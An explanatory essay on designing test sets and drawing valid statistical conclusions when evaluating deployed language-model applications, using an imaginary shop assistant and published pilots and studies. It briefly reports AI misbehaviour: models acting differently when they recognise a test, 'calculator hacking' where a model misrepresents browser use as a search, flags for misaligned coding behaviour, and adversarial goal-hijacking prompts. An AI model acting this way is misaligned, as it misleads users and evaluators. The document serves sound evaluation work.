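# Statistical validity and test-dataset design in evaluating deployed language-model applications

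## What a test result has to show about an application in use

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Most people use one through an application, such as a chatbot on a retailer's website or a tool that summarises a doctor's notes. The application is the complete system, including the model and the instructions, documents, tools and filters around it. Organisations test an application before release by running it on prepared inputs and scoring the outputs. A test case is one input and the means of scoring its output, and a test set is the full collection of test cases.

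A test set covers a tiny part of an application's later use. A company might test 200 cases and then open the application to 50,000 conversations a month. Statistical validity here means how well the results from those 200 cases support conclusions about the monthly conversations.

An imaginary online shop has a customer-support assistant that answers questions about orders, explains the returns policy and can issue refunds through a connected tool. The shop's staff write 200 test cases, run the assistant once on each, and mark 178 of the responses (89%) correct. The manager who decides on release would like to conclude that the assistant will handle about nine in ten of next month's customer requests correctly. Next month's conversations are the target population here, meaning all the uses the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about.

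### The application and its model

The shop rents its model from a developer that publishes scores on benchmarks, which are standard test sets with fixed scoring rules. The shop still needs its own test, even if the published scores are high.

A good test result for the model doesn't show that the application works, because customers never deal with the model alone. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance for testers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the usual parts of an application: an input filter, standing instructions (the system prompt), a knowledge base that supplies documents, the model, and an output filter. Any of the other parts can spoil a good model's work. For example, the knowledge base might supply last year's returns policy, or the output filter might block a reply because an order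 number looks like personal data. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) argue for testing safety at the application level for the same reason.

Experiments give some idea of how much accuracy depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and turns its text into actions. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on the same general-assistant questions under three scaffolds. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. The gap was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points. One scaffold also came with different tools, so the figures combine the effects of the scaffold and the tools. This hardly matters for evaluating applications, since users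 get both together.

Some models seem less affected than others by changes in the software around them. The developer's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a test that changed the surrounding software but kept the model, its settings and the tasks the same, and performance held up on both benchmarks. The shop can't tell from a published score whether the model it has rented is one of these.

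Small changes can also affect results. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that general-purpose additions to a prompt can improve performance on one task and degrade it on another, and that the effects vary by model and by the addition's position in the prompt.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used about 30,000 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate what share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, reflects lasting differences between the things being compared. The share was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, with model and scaffold fixed together, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to the systems it lists but a poor guide to how their models will perform elsewhere, and no leaderboard includes the shop's own combination of model and scaffold. Published scores can still help the shop draw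 up a shortlist of models.

### From a score to a conclusion

Four things have to hold before 178 out of 200 supports a statement about next month:

- the score measures the right thing;
- the cases and test conditions resemble use;
- the conclusion allows for chance;
- the result survives reasonable changes in conditions.

*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines construct validity as whether an evaluation measures the concept it is meant to measure. τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer service, shows how a test can fall short of this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark gives an application a simulated customer, a goal such as an earlier flight, and a set of company rules. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules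 don't allow it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program returning empty responses passed these tasks. The program passed 38% of all the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a system built on GPT-4o.

The shop could make the same mistake if a case about an ineligible refund checks only that no money went out, because an assistant that has crashed would pass. A pass rate also gives every failure the same weight. Twenty-two wrong answers about opening hours and 22 unauthorised refunds both produce 89%, and IMDA warns that even a 99% score can hide critical failures in the last 1%. Benchmark designers often don't show that their tests measure what they are meant to measure, which is known as construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*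 and found that only 53% came with any evidence of it.

A statistically sound test score can still lack external validity, meaning that it does not generalise from test conditions to real ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three models ten written medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of runs, each on a single scenario. Then 1,298 members of the public worked through the scenarios, most of them with help from one of the same models. Those with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and a control group using whatever they would normally use at home did better. Neither tests with exam-style questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted this result. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the gap may be a different size with current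 ones.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, tried to break that gap into parts. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients' own wording replaced the doctors', and to 64% when a single message became a conversation. They attribute the remaining 30 points, down to 34%, to what people did with the answers. The split depends partly on the order of the changes, and they caution that the numbers may not generalise. The breakdown is still useful because the shop can close the first two parts of the gap by writing test cases in customers' language and letting them run over several turns. But the shop has to watch customers to learn that they read a correct explanation of the returns label and then post the parcel to the wrong address, because no test case will reveal that.

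A different 200 cases of the same kind would have given a slightly different score by chance. Suppose an earlier version of the assistant passed 172 of another 200 cases, and the team attributes the three-point gain to its new instructions. Two sets of 200 can easily differ by that much even if the assistant hasn't changed. If both versions are tested on the same cases, the calculation is paired. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

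Finally, a test result may not hold when conditions change. In the medical trial, two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One reply recommended lying down in a dark room and the other recommended emergency care. A test set containing one of those messages would have recorded a pass or a fail depending on which message it was. At the shop, the change might be a misspelt product name, or a new model version that the developer releases in the second week of the month. IMDA calls pre-deployment tests a snapshot and suggests repeating them after significant changes to the model, the instructions or the connected systems.

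### The interval around 89%

Of the four conditions, chance is the one with a standard formula. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, caused by random variation. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. Score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, and the shop's calculation is:

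- standard deviation: √(0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 0.313
- standard error: 0.313 / √200 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points
- 95% confidence interval: 89% ± 1.96 × 2.2 points, or about 85% to 93%

The 95% describes the method, not the chance that the true rate lies between 85% and 93%. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, if evaluators repeatedly calculated such intervals in valid applications of the method, 95% of the intervals, on average, would contain the true value. The share that actually does is the method's coverage rate, which can fall below 95%, for example when evaluators apply a simple formula to a small test set. IMDA's description of the interval as a range likely to contain the true average is useful, but it omits the condition that the method be validly applied, and most problems arise when that condition isn't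 met.

Validity depends first on which quantity the shop wants to estimate. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is expected performance on exactly the cases in the test set, from generalized accuracy, which is expected performance on the wider population of similar cases. The simple interval is valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, where the choice of cases adds no uncertainty. The manager needs something like generalized accuracy. But staff wrote these cases at their desks, so the population they most plausibly represent is the other cases the same staff might have written. Applying the result to next month's customers requires an argument beyond the interval formula.

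The interval includes some of the assistant's unpredictability, since each single trial reflects it. It doesn't account for scoring mistakes by a person or a judge (a language model that scores outputs), differences between the cases and real conversations, or anything that changes after the test.

### Errors that more cases do not remove

Random error shrinks slowly as the test set grows. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error, so 800 cases with the same pass rate would give 89% plus or minus about 2.2 points, and 20,000 would give 89% plus or minus about 0.4 points. Systematic error shifts the result in one direction regardless of the number of cases.

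Suppose that 160 of the shop's 200 cases are simple questions about orders, of which the assistant passes 152 (95%), and 40 are refund disputes, of which it passes 26 (65%), for a total of 178 (89%). If next month's conversations are half simple questions and half refund disputes, the assistant will succeed in 80% of conversations overall, even though it hasn't changed. That figure is outside the interval of 85% to 93%. Testing on 20,000 cases in the old proportions would narrow the interval to roughly 88.6% to 89.4%, which would make the shop more confident in an estimate that is still about nine percentage points too high.

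*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week and by May 2021 overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4 points, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 waves.

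Their explanation rests on an identity:

total error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here n is the sample size, N the population size and σ the spread of the answers in the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer gets into the data. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. Without random selection, even a tiny ρ can cause a large error, because the square root is large when the population is much larger than the sample. With roughly 255 million US adults and 250,000 responses, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to cause an error of 17 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey in April 2021 estimated uptake no better than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

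*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the survey's designers, agrees that big surveys are no panacea, but objects that the framework accounts for only one source of survey error, sampling bias, and that no single number can summarise a survey's suitability for every purpose. That seems fair, and it applies to test sets too. A set of 200 cases that gives a poor estimate of the overall success rate may still be good for exposing a broken refund tool. But the manager is asking about the overall rate, and the identity applies to that estimate however the n items are chosen from N, even if a tester picks tidy conversations from the shop's logs. IMDA associates narrow intervals with "more trustworthy performance", but the Facebook survey shows that this is unsafe unless the sampling was sound.

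### Where evaluators disagree

Few evaluators would dispute the four conditions, but they disagree about which is most likely to fail and therefore where to focus their effort. One view, prominent in IMDA's guidance, is that testers should build the test set around foreseeable uses and risks, including rare and serious ones. Another is that cases should come from real use, because designers are poor at predicting what users will type. On a statistical view, which NIST develops, evaluators should treat the cases as a random sample from a wider population, state that assumption and calculate uncertainty from it. Hardy and colleagues are among those who would vary the test conditions, because adding tasks cannot remove uncertainty that comes from the scaffold. Others, including Rabanser and colleagues, would focus on repeated trials and altered inputs, because an average success rate doesn't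 show whether customers who ask the same question will get the same answer each time.

These approaches share a limited number of test runs. With a thousand runs, the shop can try a thousand different cases once each, or a hundred cases under ten sets of conditions.

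## The case for building test sets around foreseeable uses and risks

The shop has to test its assistant before launch, when no customer has used it. Old helpdesk emails would help a little, though people may write differently to a chatbot. Many organisations have the same problem. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Although 16 of the applications already had at least some users, most had little historical data, and 13 of the 17 teams had trouble finding or generating relevant test data.

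Even a large archive of conversations may not contain the failures that matter most. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from a customer whose new phone charger is smoking, and the assistant always replies with the returns policy. The chance that a random sample of n conversations includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 2% for 200 conversations. IMDA says that detecting a failure this rare with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance, and 99.99% takes about 92,000. The correction strengthens IMDA's point that relying on a large number of prompts is impractical. Someone who knows about product safety can think of the smoking charger and write the test case in a few minutes.

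That is the best argument for having experts choose test cases, and it applies to rare situations. Expert selection is much less useful for finding rare errors in ordinary situations. If the assistant misreads one order date in 10,000 at random, nobody can predict which conversation will contain the error.

### What the cases should cover

IMDA advises testers to start by listing the common ways people will use the application, checking which of five risks apply to each use, and judging which of those risks matter. The five risks are inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A failure is more severe if the application is connected to other systems, and more likely if it lacks human oversight. Both conditions apply to the shop's refund tool, which moves money without staff approval.

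Test cases should match the application's purpose. For example, IMDA says testers should try a medical documentation assistant on realistic clinical notes and summaries, not on multiple-choice questions. The cases should cover a broad range of topics, including unusual requests, at different levels of difficulty or severity of harm. To test accuracy, IMDA recommends both common questions and those where a mistake would have serious consequences. It also recommends questions outside the application's remit. In one of its examples, a customer asks a retail assistant whether parents should be held responsible for their children's crimes, and the assistant should decline to answer.

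IMDA also wants test sets to reflect how people interact with the application, by varying the format of the prompts, including both direct and indirect requests, and representing malicious users, novices and confident users of technology. Each set should be large enough to cover the relevant risks and small enough for people to review.

Few teams can write all of this by hand, so IMDA suggests that experts write a small seed set and testers expand it with synthetic data, usually by asking a language model for variations. Software can also quickly generate questions and expected answers from the application's own knowledge base. But if the shop's knowledge base still contains last year's returns policy, the expected answers will be out of date too, and the assistant will pass by repeating them.

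### A coverage table for the shop

A coverage table turns this advice into a plan. The shop might divide 200 new cases by topic, difficulty and type of user:

| Topic and difficulty | Regular customer | New or confused customer | Dishonest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, routine | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Orders, hard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Returns policy, routine | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Returns policy, hard | 10 | 15 | 5 |
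| Refunds, routine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refunds, hard | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The number of cases in each cell depends on how costly a mistake would be, not on expected traffic. Hard refund requests from dishonest customers may be a tiny share of conversations, but they get 25 cases because mistakes on them lose money. The cell for routine returns-policy questions from dishonest customers is empty because the policy is public and these questions give them nothing to exploit.

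Staff need rules for assigning cases to cells before they start writing them. They might call a case hard if the assistant has to combine two sources of information, or if the customer leaves out necessary information. A case that touches two topics could go under the one where a mistake would do more damage. For example, a customer might write that their mum ordered a kettle, it arrived broken, and they would like the money on their own card. This case goes under refunds, although it begins as a question about an order. The user is classed as new or confused, and the case is hard because the assistant has to check both whose order it is and which card the rules allow. The assistant passes if it sends no money to the new card and explains how the mother can claim. If two staff members place the same case in different cells, the definitions probably need work.

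The smoking charger fits none of the cells, so the shop can put it on a separate list with questions outside the assistant's scope. IMDA recommends "hard gates" for the gravest risks, meaning that a single failure on the relevant cases misses the threshold. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines such a gate with an ordinary pass mark. It offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% safe responses, but even one failure involving harmful specialised advice calls for investigation, whatever the overall score.

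### Two chatbots in the Singapore pilot

Testers in the pilot used public benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mostly to test for general risks such as toxic content. They didn't use them to check answers drawn from an organisation's own documents. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications and used application-specific test cases for nine.

The application closest to the shop's was Assure.ai, a customer-service chatbot that answers questions on topics such as opening hours and bill payments. Its developer, Fourtitude.ai, worried that a model trained overseas might not know Malaysian law and custom on race, religion and culture. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that the developer supplied 68 seed prompts on 34 high-risk topics: 11 racial, 10 religious, 9 cultural and 4 on general safety. The testing firm, AIDX, applied ten attack methods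 to each prompt, producing 680 adversarial cases. One method was goal hijacking, where the attacker tries to replace the chatbot's task with another.

AIDX found local knowledge hardest to obtain and credits the developer's prompts with making the tests more relevant. Even with those prompts, the testers found some answers hard to classify as acceptable or unacceptable, because the boundary depended on local norms and legal precedent. A benchmark written for another country would probably have drawn that boundary elsewhere. The 680 cases are also less varied than they may seem, because they consist of 68 requests, each disguised in ten ways.

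Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025). PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories of harmful behaviour. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 multi-turn conversations for each topic in the airport's knowledge base, looking for invented answers, toxic language and over-refusal, which here meant declining a question that the knowledge base could answer. No public benchmark can test for this kind of over-refusal, because the correct result depends on the airport's documents. The team measured a baseline, made improvements and retested.

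Guardrails AI concluded that fixed test sets and red-teaming sets cover only a narrow part of user behaviour, and that the more useful conversations look normal but strain the system in unexpected ways. Recurring patterns in the early results led the team to change its priorities midway. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport vice-president credits the simulations with helping to find "previously overlooked or under tested cases". However, Guardrails AI sells the simulation software, and neither account gives the number of failures that each method found. The pilot's organisers chose not to seek access to test results, and nobody in the pilot published a count comparing custom cases with public benchmarks, so the evidence that custom cases work better consists mostly of practitioners' judgements, though these are plausible.

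AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), on a multilingual knowledge assistant, reports the most specific finding, that guardrails which pass in English can fail in Chinese. An English-only benchmark would miss such a failure. But covering more languages takes more data. The shop's table has 18 cells, and four languages would make 72, leaving fewer than three cases per cell. In IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026), Professor Kankanhalli calls the lack of data the most important challenge and says that building datasets to test behaviour across cultures is extremely time-consuming.

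### How a test set loses its value

Suppose the shop's developers read the 22 failures from their original test and add a line to the instructions for each one. The assistant might now pass all 200 cases and still fail about one in nine requests that the developers haven't seen. The test set can still show whether an old fault has returned, but because the developers have already fixed the failures it found, its score is no longer a good measure of how the assistant handles new requests.

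A team can also inflate its test score without reading the failures. If it tries ten versions of the instructions, all with a true success rate of 89%, and keeps whichever scores highest on 200 cases, that version will score about 92% on average if the versions' results vary independently. The gain from luck will usually be smaller, because versions of one assistant tend to fail on the same cases, but it grows with the number of versions the team tries.

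Reusing questions from development can be hard to avoid even when an outside firm does the testing. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant with 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic. The rest were questions from the airline's internal tests, altered with changes such as misspellings or synonyms. The airline had already used the original questions to improve the assistant. The altered versions can reasonably test whether small changes in wording cause problems, but they are weaker evidence of how the assistant handles unfamiliar questions. Separate scores for the two groups would show whether the reuse had made a difference.

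Contamination happens when a model's training data include the test cases. Developers train models on text from the web, which can include published benchmarks, so a model may reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. The shop's private cases are safer than a public benchmark, as long as staff don't post them online and the model's supplier doesn't train on the requests the shop sends.

The usual way to guard against tuning to the test cases is to hold some of them back. The shop could set aside a third of the cases in each cell of its table, let the developers work with the rest, and run the held-out cases only when it is deciding on a release. Variations of one seed prompt should stay together, because otherwise the developers will have seen a close copy of a held-out case. The held-out set also becomes a little less reliable with each use, since developers make changes in response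 to disappointing scores. Cases that the developers have seen can move into the working set, and staff can write replacements.

New cases may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score might come from the test rather than the assistant. The shop therefore needs to record which versions of the test set and the assistant produced each score, and when developers first saw each case. When staff replace cases, they can run the current assistant on both the old and new sets to measure the difference. They also have to update the expected answers whenever the returns policy changes.

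NIST, the US standards institute, goes further and keeps the test data away from developers altogether. In the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) launched in July, some participants provide unreleased datasets and a task for each, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST says the first tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE tests models without the instructions, documents and tools that an application adds, so it couldn't replace the shop's own test. NIST warns in its *AITE FAQ* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

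The shop can still apply the principle by having someone who isn't building the assistant keep the held-out cases and tell the developers only the score for each cell. The developers then can't diagnose individual failures or point out that an expected answer is wrong, so the person keeping the cases has to check each failure before counting it.

### What a pass rate over chosen cases can tell the shop

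The main objection to this approach is that the result doesn't estimate anything the manager wants to know. Staff chose to make refunds 80 of the 200 cases in the shop's table, so an 82% pass rate isn't a direct estimate of the share of next month's customers who will get a correct answer. As with the vaccine surveys, adding more cases in the same proportions won't fix this.

Defenders of chosen cases can concede this and point to two other uses, one of which is finding failures. If the assistant pays a refund to a stranger's card in a test, the shop knows this can happen and can fix the cause before launch, however unusual the request was. A clean result is much weaker evidence that a failure can't happen. IMDA accepts that an application that passes a hard gate may still produce the forbidden content in a case nobody tested.

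The other use is comparison. AIDX ran the same cases on the Assure.ai chatbot and on its underlying model, and the chatbot was safer. The published figures are disguised, so we don't know by how much. AIDX says the rate of successful attacks is hard to interpret without such a baseline, and the shop could use its previous version as its baseline.

The objection still applies in part to comparisons, because the choice of cases can decide which version scores higher. Suppose a new version does ten percentage points better on refunds, three points worse on orders and the same on returns. On the shop's table, it gains about three points overall. If nine in ten real conversations are about orders and the rest are about refunds, it will do nearly two points worse in use. A version that does better in every cell is a safer choice because changing the proportions can't reverse the result, as long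 as the cases in each cell are fair examples of what customers send.

The shop will find it harder to judge whether they are fair examples. AIDX tested a Singapore health assistant with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 synthetic adversarial ones, and AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) reports that the synthetic prompts often didn't resemble what users type. The table also contains only requests that somebody at the shop thought of. If customers start pasting in long email chains from the courier and asking what went wrong, the assistant may handle them badly even though every score in the table is good.

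## The case for sampling test cases from real use

Once the assistant is live, the shop has a record of what customers ask, including the email chains from the courier, whether or not anyone expected them. People who favour sampling from real use argue that it is the surest way to learn how an application behaves in practice. For example, Mitra (2026) argues in *Spark-LLM-Eval* that practitioners need samples that reflect the real distribution of queries.

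OpenAI, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives three reasons for sampling test cases from real use. Test writers can't foresee every failure, they tend to choose situations that have caused trouble before, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of runs from conventional evaluations.

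Random selection also guards against the bias that distorted the big vaccine surveys, but only for the conversations that could have entered the sample.

### Drawing the sample

The shop first has to decide which period and users the sample covers. It might take all customer conversations from the past four weeks and leave out those that staff started while testing. Each exclusion narrows the range of conversations that the results describe. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and they note that their rates best describe the remaining traffic.

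The next choice is whether to sample messages, conversations or users. Suppose 1,000 customers used the assistant last month. Of these, 900 sent two messages each and 100 sent 42 each, so a tenth of the customers wrote 70% of the 6,000 messages. The assistant answers 95% of the light users' messages correctly and 75% of the heavy users' messages. The expected results are:

- sampling messages: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 75% = 81%
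- sampling customers, then one message from each: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%

Both figures are correct. A manager needs the first to know how many wrong answers the shop sends out, and the second to give each customer equal weight. Neither gives the share of customers who received at least one wrong answer, which would be about 19% here if errors were independent. Staff would have to read each sampled customer's full history to find that share. For refunds, the conversation is often the natural unit, because a single dispute can take several messages to settle.

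If refund disputes make up 5% of traffic, a simple random draw of 200 conversations would contain only about ten. The shop can instead divide the conversations into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each. It might take 50 refund disputes and 150 other conversations, then weight each group by its true share of traffic when it calculates the overall rate. To sort conversations into groups, it needs information that the log records for every conversation, such as whether the assistant opened the refund tool.

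Staff then remove personal data. Deleting an order number can make a case impossible to answer, so it's better to replace it with the number of an invented order in a test copy of the shop's database.

Finally, staff have to label each reply by checking it against the order and the returns policy in force that day. A log records what the assistant wrote but not whether it was right, and a customer who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up.

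### Replaying old conversations through a new version

A log only shows how the version that produced it behaved. To test a new version before release, the shop can replay stored conversations. It cuts each conversation off after one of the customer's messages and has the new version reply.

In a study published by OpenAI, Williams and colleagues replayed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

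The results for GPT-5.4 are more mixed. Across 20 rates, replay was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Replay came closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed a lot, which is where a forecast is most useful. OpenAI describes these forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers revised them after the model's release, before looking at the outcomes. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

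To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates. Most of the largest errors appeared in this replay too, so they came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The shop can run the same check on its current assistant before it trusts a replay of the next one.

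OpenAI has since used replay in release decisions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the median error on this check at 1.2-fold and forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content as under GPT-5.5. It reports two statistically significant changes, a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in unacceptable mental-health replies from 0.03% to 0.02%. However, about one comparison in ten would pass the test's threshold by chance, and the test didn't correct for the number of comparisons. OpenAI also couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software since making them.

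Replay becomes much harder after the first new reply. Suppose the old assistant asked for an order number and the customer typed it. If the new version finds the order by itself and asks which card to refund, the next recorded message is still the order number, which doesn't answer the question. Similarly, *Tokengeist* (2026) points out that a recorded tool result remains valid only if the new version makes the same call. Leaving the original replies in the history can also inflate a new version's score. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for tool use in conversation, warns that a model can pick up patterns from correct earlier turns and do better on later ones than it would in use.

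One solution is to stop after a single reply, as Williams and colleagues did. In their preliminary experiments, using several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. A single reply may be enough for counting bad replies, but the shop can't tell from it whether a refund dispute ended well.

Another solution is to simulate the user. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) used 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding assistants. They extracted what the user wanted in each session, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request, and had a language model play the user. To test this simulator, they told one assistant to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. The second assistant won 66% of comparisons when their simulator played the user and 51% to 56% when three other simulators did, where 50% is chance. But in about half of the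 replays, their simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested.

Evaluators can simulate tools too. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent tool results for internal coding work at OpenAI. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past results, a second model could no longer distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

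### Tests with real people

People can react to what the new version actually does, so evaluators also use field tests, limited pilots and live comparisons.

| Method | Requests | Reactions to replies | When the shop can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Real, but made to an older version | Missing or simulated | Before a new release, once it has logs |
| Field test | Prompted by the evaluator | Real, from recruited people | Before any launch |
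| Limited pilot | Real | Real | When it will accept some risk to customers |
| Live comparison | Real | Real, for both versions | When both versions are fit for customers |

In a field test, recruited people use the application in realistic situations. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people trying to break their rules, and with people using them normally. People in the last group received a goal, such as planning a meal around their own dietary needs, and could talk to the application for as long as they liked. Afterwards they answered a questionnaire, including a question about how likely they were to cook the meal.

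NIST (2025) gave example risk scores from 0 to 10 for one application on each task. The television application's score rose from 2.29 with fixed prompts to 4.29 in the field test, while the meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 2.80. The fixed tests used only three prompts for television and eight for meals, and *Branching Out* (2025), which presents the scoring method, cautions that the pilot results don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. Still, the results suggest that a handful of prompts can understate or overstate risk. The shop probably shouldn't rely on a satisfaction survey either, because users rated risks lower than the annotators did for the meal planner and higher for the television application. However, in 111 of 741 judgements made before calibration, annotators couldn't determine whether an application had broken its rules.

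Field testers don't have a real problem, such as a broken kettle, or their own money at stake, and the evaluator chooses their tasks. A field test therefore can't show how often customers will bring each kind of problem.

A limited pilot can provide test cases from real use before a full launch. For example, a shop might open its chat assistant to a random 5% of its customers for a month, with staff ready to step in. Volunteers would be easier to find but may be more patient with chatbots than most customers. If the full service would handle 50,000 conversations a month, the pilot would produce about 2,500. A sample that size has only a 22% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

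In a live comparison, the shop assigns customers at random to the old or new version and compares their outcomes. Because both groups face the same sales, postal delays and holidays, those events can't explain a difference between them, though chance still can. The shop should assign customers rather than messages, so that nobody switches versions halfway through a dispute. It should also measure more than requests for a human agent, because by that measure alone, a version that makes customers give up will look like an improvement.

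### Monitoring after release

Suppose staff label 100 random conversations a day and raise an alarm whenever that day's ordinary 95% interval excludes 89%, the success rate at launch. Even if the true success rate stays the same, each day has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Pooling all the results since launch and recalculating each evening lowers that chance, but it is still more than a quarter over 30 evenings and keeps rising after that. The 95% applies to a single interval from a sample whose size the evaluator fixed in advance, and each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm.

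Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for methods that allow for repeated looks. One simple method keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the shop would be worried if the failure rate rose from 11% to 20%. For each labelled conversation, staff multiply the score by 0.20/0.11 (about 1.82) if the assistant failed and by 0.80/0.89 (about 0.90) if it succeeded. If the failure rate is still 11%, the average multiplier is:

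0.11 × (0.20/0.11) + 0.89 × (0.80/0.89) = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Staff can check after every conversation without increasing that chance. If the failure rate is 20% from the start, the score will typically reach 20 after roughly 90 to 100 conversations, or about a day's labelling.

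This method is slow to detect a fault that begins later, because after two good months the score will be far below 1 and will take a long time to climb back. Change-point methods are designed for this situation, and one of them resets the score to 1 whenever it falls lower. With resets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the shop chooses a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare. Xie describes this choice as balancing false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change.

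The failure rate can also change even when the assistant stays the same. In the ChatGPT data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. At the shop, an alarm in early January might only mean that people are returning presents. Xie suggests responses such as human review or suspending a feature, but doesn't test the methods on a live application.

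### Privacy, missing users and rare harms

One objection to sampling real conversations is that customers didn't write to the shop to supply test cases. Defenders reply that evaluators can ask permission, remove identifying details and publish only totals, as OpenAI did. These steps help, but a customer's story can identify them even without a name, and people who refuse permission may ask about different things from those who agree.

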